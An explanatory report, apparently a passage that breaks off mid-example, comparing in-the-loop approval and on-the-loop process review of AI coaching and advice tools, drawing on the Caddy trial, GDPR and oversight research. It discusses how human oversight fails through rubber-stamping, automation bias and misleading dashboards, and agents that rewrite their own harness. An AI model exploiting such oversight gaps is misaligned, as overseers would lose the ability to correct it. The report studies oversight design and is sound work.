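# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of AI in coaching, advice and other people-facing services

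## What in the loop and on the loop mean

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop are two arrangements for keeping a person in charge of an automated system. With a human in the loop, no decision or answer takes effect without that person's input, usually an approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default, and a person outside it can stop, correct or redesign what it does. The terms come from control engineering and the debate over autonomous weapons. Regulators, companies and researchers now apply them to many kinds of AI systems, including those that coach, tutor and advise people, but do not always use them in the same way.

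Suppose a company offers its employees an AI coach. Employees write to it about a difficult manager, a promotion that went to someone else, or bad sleep before a presentation. The AI produces 2,000 replies a week, of which 20 (1%) are faulty. In one of these, the AI assures an employee that her manager must keep a health problem secret, though this contradicts company policy. In another, it offers time-management tips to a man who has just described being bullied. The employees are the clients, the firm that built the AI is the provider, and the company is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

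The company could use case review, in which a human coach checks each reply in a queue and must approve it before it reaches the client. At one minute per reply, this takes her 33 hours and 20 minutes a week, most of a full-time job. On average, one reply in every hundred is faulty, and any faults she misses reach clients with her approval.

The company could instead send the replies immediately and have the same coach review 100 of them every Friday, along with the surrounding conversations. This is process review, in which she examines many past answers together to change the instructions, limits or workflow that produced them. A random hundred would contain one faulty reply on average, though she can improve her chances of finding faulty replies by searching for conversations that mention illness, for example. All 20 faulty replies will have reached clients by then. But when she finds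 the mistake about health problems, she can write the company's actual policy into the AI's instructions, and if the change works, no later client will receive that bad advice.

### A gate and a switch

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the two roles by cause and effect. A person is in the loop of a process if the process cannot produce an effective output without her contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, when nobody outside it steps in, but she can prevent, change or override that output or change the process itself. The paper compares the first role to a gate, which is the coach's role in the approval queue, and the second to a switch, which is her role in the Friday review.

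One quick way to apply the definitions is to ask what happens when the coach is off sick. Replies in the approval queue pile up, and clients receive nothing. With the Friday review, all 2,000 replies still go out, including the 20 faulty ones, but nobody repairs those.

Baum and Laux regard this as a difference in kind, and they point to an older classification that doesn't mark it. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a scale of automation on which the machine has more authority at each level. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The coaching service's approval queue is level 5. At level 6, each reply would go out after ten minutes unless the coach blocked it. An attentive coach with enough time would stop the same replies at both levels. But if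 she spends the afternoon in meetings, clients wait for their answers at level 5 and receive answers that nobody has checked at level 6.

A coach who must approve each reply before it goes out is in the loop, even if she approves 2,000 a week and hasn't rejected one since the spring. Baum and Laux state explicitly that a mandatory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it has become. If she instead watches replies go out live and leaves all of them alone, she is on the loop, because no reply depends on her. Her watching still matters, because she would stop a bad reply if one appeared.

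Whether a person is in or on the loop also depends on which process is meant. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues for dropping the loop vocabulary in *The End of the Loop*, uses the example of adaptive cruise control. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop because she steers and sets the cruise control. If the process is keeping speed and distance, she is on the loop because the car does that by itself while she monitors it.

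For advice services, it makes more sense to treat the process as ending when the AI's reply reaches the client. An employee can always ignore what an AI coach tells her, so counting her decision as part of the process would put a human in the loop of every advice service and make the term meaningless. The relevant person is instead the overseer, whom the deployer has assigned and equipped to monitor the AI system and to intervene, either in individual cases or in the process as a whole.

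### Three forms of on-the-loop oversight

A person on the loop can monitor the system while it runs, review its work afterwards, or set rules for it in advance. Baum and Laux call these forms synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory.

Most people picture the arrangement as live monitoring, in which someone watches a dashboard and can stop the system. In the coaching service, the coach would follow conversations on a screen and take over when one went wrong. Of the three forms, only live monitoring can protect a client from a specific bad reply, but it gives the coach little time to act. The service's 2,000 replies come to 50 an hour over a 40-hour week, and unless the company builds in a delay, the coach has only the seconds between the AI writing a reply and the client reading it.

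In review after the fact, the overseer reads logs a day or a week later, so her corrections affect only what the system does next. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed a real case for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for their weekly exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week, looked for undesired behaviour by the assistant, and wrote feedback on how it should behave. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of this feedback before it affected students, so the team used it to update the model only once. The limited use of feedback matters because a person on the loop must be able to change the output or the process, and a reviewer whose findings lead to no change does not meet that definition.

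Baum and Laux distinguish live monitoring from later review by whether the overseer can still act before the output takes effect, however many hours pass. They therefore class decisions that go out only after a batch review as live oversight with a delay. This fits poorly with their own rule on sign-offs. A coach is a gate if the day's coaching replies wait until she releases them, however large the batch, and a switch if they go out at six o'clock unless she blocks them.

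Setting rules in advance suits systems that act too fast for anyone to watch. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car's emergency brake. No passenger can correct the braking as it happens, but a person can adjust the brake's sensitivity and trigger distance beforehand. The equivalents in the coaching service are instructions such as "do not advise on medication" or "pass every conversation about harassment to a human coach".

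Baum and Laux set three conditions that distinguish being on the loop from ordinary engineering, which also sets rules in advance. The rules must govern a system already in service, they must aim at a specific setting of use and, most importantly, the person must be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the rules accordingly, since a choice that nobody can revisit counts as design. The coach's instructions qualify because she rewrites them based on what she reads on Fridays. Rules in advance and review after the fact thus form one cycle, in which the deployer sets the system up, lets it run, inspects the results and adjusts the set-up. The provider remains responsible for the system's design and updates throughout this cycle and beyond it. The coach can rewrite instructions, but she would normally need the provider to alter the underlying model.

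Many writers use "on the loop" for live monitoring alone. The survey of terms in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes the human on the loop as a supervisor who intervenes only when necessary. In *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military ethics, this person monitors the system and can override it. The guide adds an "over-the-loop" role for someone with strategic oversight but less control over details. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) reserves "on the loop" for low-risk systems that run independently while people monitor them and step in when anomalies occur. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, covers only real-time human oversight, because that is when a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

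Other writers find that too narrow. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes current in-the-loop and on-the-loop approaches as focused on immediate interaction between individuals and systems, and argues for extending them to requirements, design, operation and governance. The rest of this report uses "on the loop" in Baum and Laux's wide sense, mostly to mean reviewing and redesigning the process. An AI coach can answer hundreds of people in the time a supervisor needs to read a few conversations, and a fault in its instructions will recur until somebody changes them.

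### One person in both roles

The same person can be in the loop for some decisions and on the loop for others. The coach who rewrites the AI's instructions on Friday may also receive the conversations about harassment that the AI passes on, where no answer goes out until she has written or approved it. She is in the loop for those conversations and on the loop for the rest. Likewise, in Baum and Laux's self-driving car, the driver is in the loop for the destination, because the car cannot set it without her, and on the loop for the driving, because she can take over.

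Hospitals divide the roles among several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool. The radiologist does the clinical task and also oversees the tool in real time, checking for false alarms and missed findings, overriding the tool where necessary and editing its draft report. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many patients. A governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it. The radiologist works on the current scan, whereas the other three can change how the hospital uses the tool.

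A coach who both approves the AI's replies and oversees the service as a whole gets to know the AI's habits well, which helps her see what its instructions lack. But she is also part of the service she is supposed to judge. Baum and Laux warn of role conflicts and a loss of critical distance, and they recommend that someone independent of the daily work look at the overall patterns. They also hold that the "human oversight" that laws such as the EU AI Act require is by nature an on-the-loop role, even when the person who exercises it is also in the loop.

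### Where the terms come from

Engineers had the idea of a human in the loop before modern AI existed. In supervisory control, a person gives commands to an automatic controller, such as an aircraft's autopilot, and monitors how it carries them out. DiNapoli traces the phrase to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA, which divided control systems into only two kinds, those with a human in the loop and those without.

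The third position became prominent with autonomous weapons. In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch distinguished robots that select targets and use force only on a human command (in the loop), those that do so under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that do so with no human input (out of the loop). Speed was often the issue in choosing between them. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, the head of the North American air defence command, told a US Senate committee that the military had to move from the human in the loop to the human on the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance". Human Rights Watch and O'Shaughnessy both assumed an operator who watches in real time, which may be why so many later writers do too.

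In aviation, a "human in the loop" is a person who must prevent unintended harm, and in weapons it is a person who must authorise serious actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, identify a third source of the term in machine learning, where people label examples or give feedback from which a model learns. A supplier who advertises a "human in the loop" today may mean any or all of these, so the buyer learns little from the phrase alone.

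The vocabulary reached European AI policy in 2019, when the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body set up by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). Pratesi and Siebert reproduce the group's definitions in *Human Agency and Oversight*. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Human-on-the-loop means that a person can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system's operation. The group also used a broader term, human-in-command, which means that a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its social and economic effects, and decide when and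 how to use it, or whether to use it at all. In the invented company, this person would be the director who decides whether employees get an AI coach and which subjects it may discuss.

These definitions only partly match the gate and the switch. The expert group's version of "on the loop" is wider than the military one because it includes work on the design. Its version of "in the loop" requires only that a human be *able* to intervene in every cycle. A coach with ten minutes to veto each reply is therefore in the loop under the 2019 wording, while Baum and Laux would put her on it. The meaning of "in command" also varies. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate it with a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's predictions about safety risks in a clinical trial. If those predictions have no effect until she approves them, she is a gate. When reading documents on oversight, it is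 therefore safer to ask what happens when the human does nothing than to rely on the label.

### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

DiNapoli also criticizes the vocabulary for setting no minimum standard for the quality of the human's involvement. A person can be in or on the loop and do nothing useful. The literature repeatedly uses two terms for how this happens.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. The coach shows it in the approval queue if the bullied man's message troubles her but she approves the time-management tips anyway because the AI is usually right. She shows it on a Friday if she reads only the conversations that the software has marked as risky and assumes the rest are fine. EDPS concludes that if people accept a recommendation mainly because a system produced it, the decision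 is in effect automated, even if the service describes itself as mere decision support. It calls this "quasi-automation", a term from a 2019 paper by Wagner. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but in practice frequently followed the tool. This is at best suggestive evidence of bias, since officers would also follow a tool often if it were often right.

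Rubber-stamping means routinely approving outputs without judging them. Trust in the machine, quotas and tiredness can all lead to it. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian government system known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. According to EDPS, staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under internal targets that favoured quantity over accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues describe a milder and more familiar form, "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, receive so many permission requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Faas and colleagues conclude that an approval step provides no oversight if people complete it as a matter of routine.

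Rubber-stamping is hard to detect from outside. In the coaching service, a perfect reviewer approves 1,980 replies a week and rejects 20. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 20 replies at random leaves the same totals in the log. The two differ in their catch rate, the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer stops or corrects, which is 100% for the perfect reviewer and, on average, 1% for the other. The company can calculate this rate only if somebody else establishes which replies were faulty.

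## The case for a human in each decision

The case for keeping a human in the loop of an advice service rests on four claims: a wrong answer does damage as soon as the client acts on it, the AI has only part of the information about the client's situation, someone must be accountable for the advice, and some matters are serious enough that a client deserves another person's judgement. People can make this case while admitting that reviewers get tired and trust the machine too much. A service can accept one claim and reject the rest. Each claim supports case review, but what the reviewer needs to do depends on the claim.

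### Caddy's approval desk

Citizens Advice is a network of charities in England and Wales that gives free advice on matters such as benefits, debt and housing. Its branch for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built Caddy, an AI assistant for advisers, and developed it further with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team. Before Caddy, a trainee with a difficult case messaged a supervisor and waited for a reply. According to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, there were too few experienced supervisors for the number of questions, so clients waited longer.

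Suppose a client asks whether a part-time job will reduce her benefits. The question then goes through five steps:

1. The adviser types it into Caddy, which runs inside the office's usual chat software.
2. Caddy searches a small set of trusted sources, mainly the government's website and Citizens Advice's own knowledge base, and drafts a reply with links to the passages it used.
3. A supervisor reads the draft, adds corrections or context in a text box, and presses thumbs up or thumbs down.
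4. If she approves, the adviser receives the draft with her additions. If she rejects it, the adviser sees only her comments, as the developers' guide, *Introducing Caddy*, explains.
5. The adviser passes the answer on to the client and can put it in terms that suit her.

Caddy's drafts reach the adviser only after a supervisor has approved them. Caddy has no contact with the client, so the adviser can still reword or drop an approved draft. Citizens Advice made it a principle that clients always speak to a human and that a supervisor reviews every AI reply.

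### Stopping harm before it reaches the client

A client who is wrongly told that she cannot appeal against a benefits decision may let the deadline pass. An overseer who later finds the mistake and corrects the AI's instructions can protect other clients, but this client has already missed her chance to appeal. In *AI in advice and advocacy* (2026), Barrett and Beaumont describe the responsible use of AI as the biggest question for Citizens Advice, because poor advice can have significant consequences for its clients. The case for human review of each decision is strongest where clients act quickly and cannot easily undo what they have done. It is much weaker for tips on sleeping before a presentation, where the service can correct a mistake the next day with little harm done.

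Stuart Pearson, who presented Caddy to the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations (SCVO), was asked whether the supervisor's step was unnecessary and whether the money would be better spent on training. In SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), he calls the step "a crucial safeguard" against AI errors where accuracy matters most, but he also mentions plans to automate responses that are consistently correct. His defence therefore depends on the error rate, and would no longer apply to any kind of question that Caddy reliably got right.

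This argument also depends on the supervisor noticing the errors. If the coach in the invented service catches 80% of the week's 20 faulty replies, four still reach clients. If she catches only 20%, 16 do, and the company pays the same for her time. Trials of reviewers, which a later section covers, therefore matter more to this argument than to the other three.

### Facts that the system was never given

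An AI can give correct general advice that is wrong for a particular person. The digital consultancy dxw found this problem in a three-month experiment at England's Department for Education, where a central team of experts answers policy questions from regional officers. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) describes two AI assistants that answered from official guidance. Officers first judged the answers to old questions, then used an improved assistant on new ones for two weeks. It could not give a nuanced answer when the question depended on local circumstances, but it was good at finding the relevant national guidance for an expert who knew those circumstances. dxw concluded that the human should remain the decision maker and use the AI as a researcher. This is dxw's account of its own project and gives no error rates, though it is candid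 about where the assistant failed.

Researchers at i.AI tested an AI system called Medguard on real primary care records from the National Health Service, using 277 cases that experts had reviewed. According to i.AI's *Building better frontline services*, the system detected every known prescribing problem but raised false alarms in 17% of patients. It identified all the relevant issues and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases. i.AI attributes this mainly to poor reasoning about the patient's context rather than gaps in medical knowledge. Supplying missing facts, for instance by having the AI ask follow-up questions as Caddy's developers planned, will therefore not be enough if a system also misjudges the facts it has.

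But the reviewer must know those facts herself. Caddy's supervisor sees the question as the adviser typed it, and in the pilot, vague questions produced poor answers. If the adviser forgot to mention that the client's partner had just moved out, the supervisor has no more information about the client than Caddy does. The adviser does know the client, so this argument supports review by the adviser better than review by the supervisor. It gives little support to having a coach approve hundreds of replies to employees she has never met, unless she can read the whole conversation or ask a question.

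### Someone who answers for the advice

Immigration advice in the UK is regulated, and organisations need accreditation to give it. Pearson says Caddy complies because it only drafts responses and does not give advice itself. A supervisor who works under the organisation's accreditation validates the draft, so the regulator and the client both know whom to ask if the advice is bad.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about councils and care providers in England, uses AI to give the public information but leaves decisions to staff. In *Introducing the new virtual assistant*, Amerdeep Clarke, the Ombudsman, announces an AI assistant that answers questions about the complaints process at any time of day, and promises that every decision on a complaint will still be "made by a real person, properly informed and accountable". Much coaching lies between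 giving information and making decisions. A reply about whether to report a bully is not a formal decision, but it can affect someone's life more than many formal decisions do.

Approval establishes who is responsible for the advice, but it does not guarantee that the approver can explain it. Caddy makes explaining easier by linking to its sources, so a supervisor can compare the draft with the official text. A coach who approves a reply about a difficult manager has no such text and could give only her own reasons. A company can also make a named director answerable for its AI coach without having anyone approve individual replies. Accountability therefore justifies requiring approval of each reply mainly in fields such as immigration advice, law or medicine, where a professional takes responsibility for each piece of advice.

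### A person's judgement on serious matters

The fourth argument is that someone facing eviction is owed the attention of a person who can understand what losing a home means. On this view, an AI's answer would not fulfill that duty even if the AI never made a mistake.

The British public seems to agree, at least in general terms. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 3,014 people, in which 81% agreed that AI cannot replace a human adviser for complex or sensitive problems. If an AI tool contradicted a free, independent advice service, 47% said they would follow the service and 12% the AI. AdviceUK is a network of such services, so it has an interest in the result. Respondents may also have agreed that AI "cannot replace" an adviser because they doubt its accuracy (74% would worry about incorrect or misleading advice). In that case, their agreement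 reflects the first argument rather than a belief that clients are owed a human.

In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review of research on courts and tribunals for the Nuffield Foundation, Sargeant (2026) finds that people regard human oversight as vital to a fair process. But the limited British evidence suggests that even modest help from AI makes a process seem less fair and transparent, so a human's approval may not fully undo this effect. In some studies from other countries, though, groups that already distrusted the system saw AI as a chance to make it fairer.

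Citizens Advice has called for a "right to talk to a human" at banks, energy companies and other essential services. Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot* describes research in which 14% of people who could not reach a human adviser gave up on their problem. A right to talk to a human would let clients leave the chatbot, but it would not require anyone to approve the chatbot's replies. Conversely, an employee whose AI coach has a hidden reviewer receives a person's judgement without ever meeting that person. Caddy provides both human contact and human review, because the client talks to an adviser and a supervisor has checked the draft.

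### What the Caddy trial measured

Citizens Advice piloted Caddy for four to six weeks in six local offices. The official summary, *Caddy*, gives the initial results of a randomised controlled trial and names the government's technology department, i.AI and the local branch as the organisations behind the tool. UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that the results came from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, and that a control group worked without it.

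Supervisors could approve 80% of Caddy's drafts without revision. According to Stanford Law School, producing an answer with Caddy and having a supervisor validate it took about four minutes, compared with ten minutes previously. Advisers with Caddy were about twice as likely to say they felt confident in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

These results favour Caddy over the old way of working, though the advisers reported the last two themselves. They are much weaker evidence about the supervisor's step. The 80% is an approval rate, although Stanford Law School treats it as the share of correct answers. Like the totals in the coaching service's log, this rate does not show how many faulty drafts the supervisors let through.

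The trial compared advisers with and without the whole arrangement of Caddy and a supervisor, so it did not isolate the effect of the supervisor's review. A test of that would compare Caddy with and without a supervisor and have independent experts judge the advice that clients received. The trial's best evidence for review is that supervisors did not pass on a fifth of drafts as written. They prevented a great deal of bad advice if most of those drafts contained real faults, but little if they mainly added links or improved the wording. The official summary does not break down the revisions, nor does it state how many advisers took part or how i.AI assigned them to groups. *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025) refers readers only to "some details" of Caddy's evaluation.

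Even so, Caddy has more public evidence behind it than most tools of its kind. Sargeant counted 45 AI and data-driven tools in use or development in the justice system and advice services, and found a public evaluation for only seven. She found no evaluation of a British deployment that examined whether human oversight worked in practice, though she notes that policy and judicial guidance treat that oversight as the main safeguard.

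### Automated decisions in European and British law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the best-known legal expression of the case for a human in each decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

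A company might try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee confirm whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that option on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if an AI coach rated employees' readiness for leadership and managers almost always promoted according to the rating, the rating could count as the decision.

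Britain has moved the other way. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a human rubber stamp does not change its status. But organisations may take such decisions more freely than before, except where they use sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and, if asked, provide human intervention and a way to contest it. For most significant decisions, human involvement is therefore required only when the affected person requests it.

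Both laws concern decisions about people, which leaves out most coaching, tutoring and advice. They can apply when a system rejects a loan application, screens job applicants, refuses a student a place on a course or produces a rating that prevents an employee's promotion. They would not normally apply when an AI tutor explains fractions badly or an AI coach gives an employee poor advice about her manager, because the client decides what to do. They also do not require the supervisor in Caddy's case, since the benefits office decides on the claim and Citizens Advice only advises. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, Article 14, applies to high-risk systems and does not generally require approval of each output.

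### State laws on AI therapy

Some American states regulate conversations with AI when they amount to therapy. In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, under which only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and certain supporting tasks, such as keeping records, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. AI may produce treatment plans and recommendations only if the professional reviews and approves them. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

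Illinois therefore requires a gate for plans but bans AI from conversations altogether. Nevada's law, in force since July 2025, bars companies from offering AI as a provider of mental health care and public schools from using it to do their counsellors' mental health work. Utah allows mental health chatbots, but suppliers must disclose that the chatbots are AI and may not sell users' health information. Since January 2026, California has prohibited AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice.

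The line between coaching and therapy is harder to draw. The Illinois law defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health, and it exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. Advice about a missed promotion seems safely outside this definition, so the AI coach could give it without a reviewer. But if the coach guided the bullied employee through exercises for his anxiety, that might count as therapy and be unlawful, whatever the company called the service.

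### Delay, price and limited reach

Supporters of case review accept that it is slow. A four-minute wait is short for an adviser who used to wait ten, but an AI alone could answer in seconds. Some advisers in the Caddy pilot wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and the team considered letting experienced advisers do this. The team also planned a collection of vetted answers that advisers could use without a supervisor's review, which might lead to a chatbot for clients with basic legal questions.

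Review also takes staff time for every answer. The Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes a debt charity's test of AI-drafted letters that confirm to clients what an adviser has told them. Of more than 500 letters, over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed less than two to three minutes of editing. That takes little time compared with writing each letter from scratch, but someone still has to read them all to find the remaining 8% or so that need more work. In the invented coaching service, ten times as many replies would take 333 hours a week to review, which is the work of more than eight full-time coaches.

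The most serious drawback of requiring a human in each decision is that some people get no help. Of the 188 member organisations that answered AdviceUK's 2026 survey, 51% had turned clients away in the past year for lack of capacity. Supporters reply that a service without enough reviewers should use less AI rather than review less of its output. It can use AI for notes and searches, keep it away from dangerous subjects, and send only as many answers as its staff can check. AdviceUK wants AI to take over routine administration while government funds more advisers. Sargeant similarly recommends building public-facing tools for sensitive subjects into human support instead of offering them on their own.

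This reply protects the quality of the service's own advice, but people the service turns away can still ask a general chatbot, whose answers nobody reviews. In AdviceUK's poll, 35% of adults had already used an AI tool for advice or information on a problem such as money, housing or the law. If Citizens Advice does not give them an unreviewed answer, they may get one from ChatGPT instead, without the trusted sources. A supporter can respond that a charity is responsible only for its own advice. That is persuasive on accountability, but it does not show that the client is better off.

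Caddy's expansion will make the principle harder to maintain. By September 2026 more than 40 local offices used it and over 70 were waiting, and i.AI hoped to reach all 250. The official summary of the trial says human review "always" happens, but i.AI's more recent *Building better frontline services* says Caddy routes responses for human checks "when needed". The new wording would fit the plans for exceptions that the team discussed in 2025, but it does not prove that any office has dropped the supervisor's approval.

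## The case for a human who oversees and redesigns the process

When a supervisor at Citizens Advice corrects one of Caddy's drafts, one client gets better advice. Unless somebody also changes Caddy, it can repeat the mistake for the next client with the same question, and a supervisor has to notice it again. People who favour process review want overseers to spend their time on the causes of mistakes. They add that some faults can't be seen in any single answer, that nobody can check everything a fast system produces, and that people who take part in a process all day are badly placed to judge it.

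### Correcting the answer or its cause

Much of the recent argument comes from software engineering, where AI agents write code faster than people can read it. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Kief Morris (2026) of the technology consultancy Thoughtworks argues that people should "build and manage the working loop" rather than leave the agents alone or inspect every line they write. The loop is the cycle in which agents write code, test it and try again. The specifications, quality checks and workflow guidance that control this cycle form the agents' "harness".

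Morris finds the difference between being in and on the loop clearest when someone dislikes a result. A person in the loop fixes the result or tells the agent to fix it, while a person on the loop changes the harness so that it produces better results from then on. In the coaching service, the approver would rewrite the reply about keeping a health problem secret, and the process reviewer would add the company's policy to the AI's instructions.

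Process review makes someone responsible for finding the cause of repeated mistakes. An approver could do this too, and if she corrected the same mistake six times in a week, she would probably mention it to someone. But approvals already take 33 of her working hours, and her job is to clear the queue.

Morris argues from professional experience and offers no measurements of his own. His case is also easier to make for code than for coaching. A software team can run automatic tests within minutes, but a coach may learn only weeks later, if ever, whether advice about a manager turned out well.

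Morris also expects people to hand over part of the redesign to agents, which would recommend changes to their own harness. People would approve the changes at first, but eventually those with good enough scores would take effect automatically. He admits that this might end up looking like a process with no human in it. In a coaching service, this arrangement could bring back a worse form of rubber-stamping, because carelessly approving a new instruction would affect every client instead of one.

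### Single-loop and double-loop learning

The American organisational theorist Chris Argyris drew a related distinction in the 1970s, partly with Donald Schön. In single-loop learning, people detect and correct an error without questioning the rule or goal behind their action. In double-loop learning, they question the rule or goal too. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that switches on the heating when a room gets colder than its setting. Double-loop learning would include asking whether the setting is right.

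Process review, like case review, can be what Argyris calls single-loop learning. When the coach writes the health policy into the AI's instructions, she makes the AI follow an existing policy more closely without changing the policy. This protects far more clients than correcting one reply, but it would become double-loop learning only if she asked whether an AI should answer questions about employees' health at all.

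Argyris also found that capable people resist this kind of question when it concerns their own work. In his 1991 article *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, he described management consultants who readily analysed their clients' failings but became defensive about their own part in a disappointing project. An approver who looks for patterns in faulty replies has a similar problem, because she approved every faulty reply that reached a client.

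This adds to the loss of critical distance that Baum and Laux fear in anyone who is part of the process. But people outside the process can lose that distance too. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an AI warning system in intensive care and whose judgment of danger gradually comes to match the system's. A coach who reads the AI's replies every Friday for a year may likewise come to see their patterns as normal. Colleagues who have not been reading the replies could help by independently judging some of the same conversations.

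### Faults that no single answer reveals

Suppose an AI coach encourages 60% of the men who ask about pay to negotiate, but only 40% of the women. It advises the rest to prepare for their next appraisal. Either reply could suit a particular employee, so a reviewer who reads the replies one at a time has no reason to reject any of them. The difference appears only when someone compares the advice given to men and women over several hundred conversations. That person can then investigate the cause by giving the AI the same conversation twice and changing only the employee's sex.

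A company with an approval queue could make this comparison too, because it logs every reply. It would then be doing process review alongside its approvals, so unequal treatment is a reason to add process review but not to abolish approval. The comparison also requires the company to know which clients are men and which are women, which may be awkward for a service that promises anonymity.

The volume of AI output is a stronger argument against requiring human approval. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) list a known problem of AI-assisted software development: AI output grows faster than people's capacity to review it. In the coaching service, reading a sample of 100 replies on a Friday takes the same time whether the AI sends 2,000 a week or 20,000. The sample is just as likely to contain a fault of a given frequency, but at the higher volume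 ten times as many clients will have encountered that fault by then.

Thoughtworks' *Cybernetics and the “human-on-the-loop” in agentic coding* uses cybernetician Ross Ashby's law to explain the problem: a controller needs at least as many possible responses as the system it controls has states. A person who checks every output of a fast system cannot keep up with that variety. She can reduce what reaches her with summaries and alerts, and extend her influence with written rules that apply to every output. The article compares her to a manager, who runs an organisation without checking everything her staff do.

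Summaries can also hide the faults she needs to see. The article's example is a dashboard that alerts a developer only when a success rate falls below 98%. In the coaching service, where 99% of replies are sound, that alarm would not go off even though 20 clients a week received faulty advice. The article recommends that the developer select three complex code changes at random each week and study them in depth. It calls this double-loop learning, and the term fits if her reading leads her to change what the dashboard measures.

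### The supervision of human coaches

Human coaches already work under a form of process review. Professional bodies such as the European Mentoring and Coaching Council expect their members to have regular supervision, in which a coach discusses her practice with an experienced colleague. She might describe a client who is making no progress, or a session that left her uneasy. The supervisor asks what she assumed, what she avoided saying and how the client's employer might be influencing the work. He does not attend the sessions or approve what she says in them.

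Suppose three of a coach's clients have quit their jobs within a few months. Each decision made sense in its own session. Her supervisor might ask whether being glad she left a bad job herself affects the questions she asks clients. An approver who checked one session at a time would probably miss this pattern, and a coaching conversation would be impossible if every sentence had to wait for approval.

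The overseer of an AI coach can read whole conversations, provided that clients know someone may do so, whereas a human coach's supervisor hears only what the coach remembers and chooses to report. In other respects the comparison favours human coaches. A trained coach can notice during a session that a client is frightened and change course, and supervision relies on that skill. A human coach's bad habits affect a few dozen people at most, while a faulty instruction affects every client of the AI. The precedent of coaching supervision supports letting a competent practitioner work without approval, but it leaves open whether a particular AI is competent enough.

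### One full review cycle

Suppose the AI in the invented service urges clients to confront their managers without asking what they risk by doing so. On Friday, the coach first draws 100 replies, each with its surrounding conversation. She takes 50 at random from the week's 2,000 and 50 from the 150 that concern a conflict with a manager, because a mistake there could lead to someone losing their job. The random 50 give her a rough idea of how the whole service is doing. The other 50 give her a better chance of finding serious faults, but she cannot use them to estimate the overall error rate.

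For each faulty reply, she records what is wrong, how badly it could hurt the client and what a good reply would have done. Two replies worry her. A woman on probation wrote that her manager took credit for her work, and the AI told her to raise it with him the next day. A man wrote that his manager was threatening him with a bad appraisal, and the AI gave him much the same advice. The coach classifies both replies as "missing question about risk" rather than "wrong tone", since a gentler version would be just as dangerous. To find out whether this is a coincidence, she reads the other 100 replies about managers and finds four more with the same fault, bringing the total to six of the week's 20 faulty replies.

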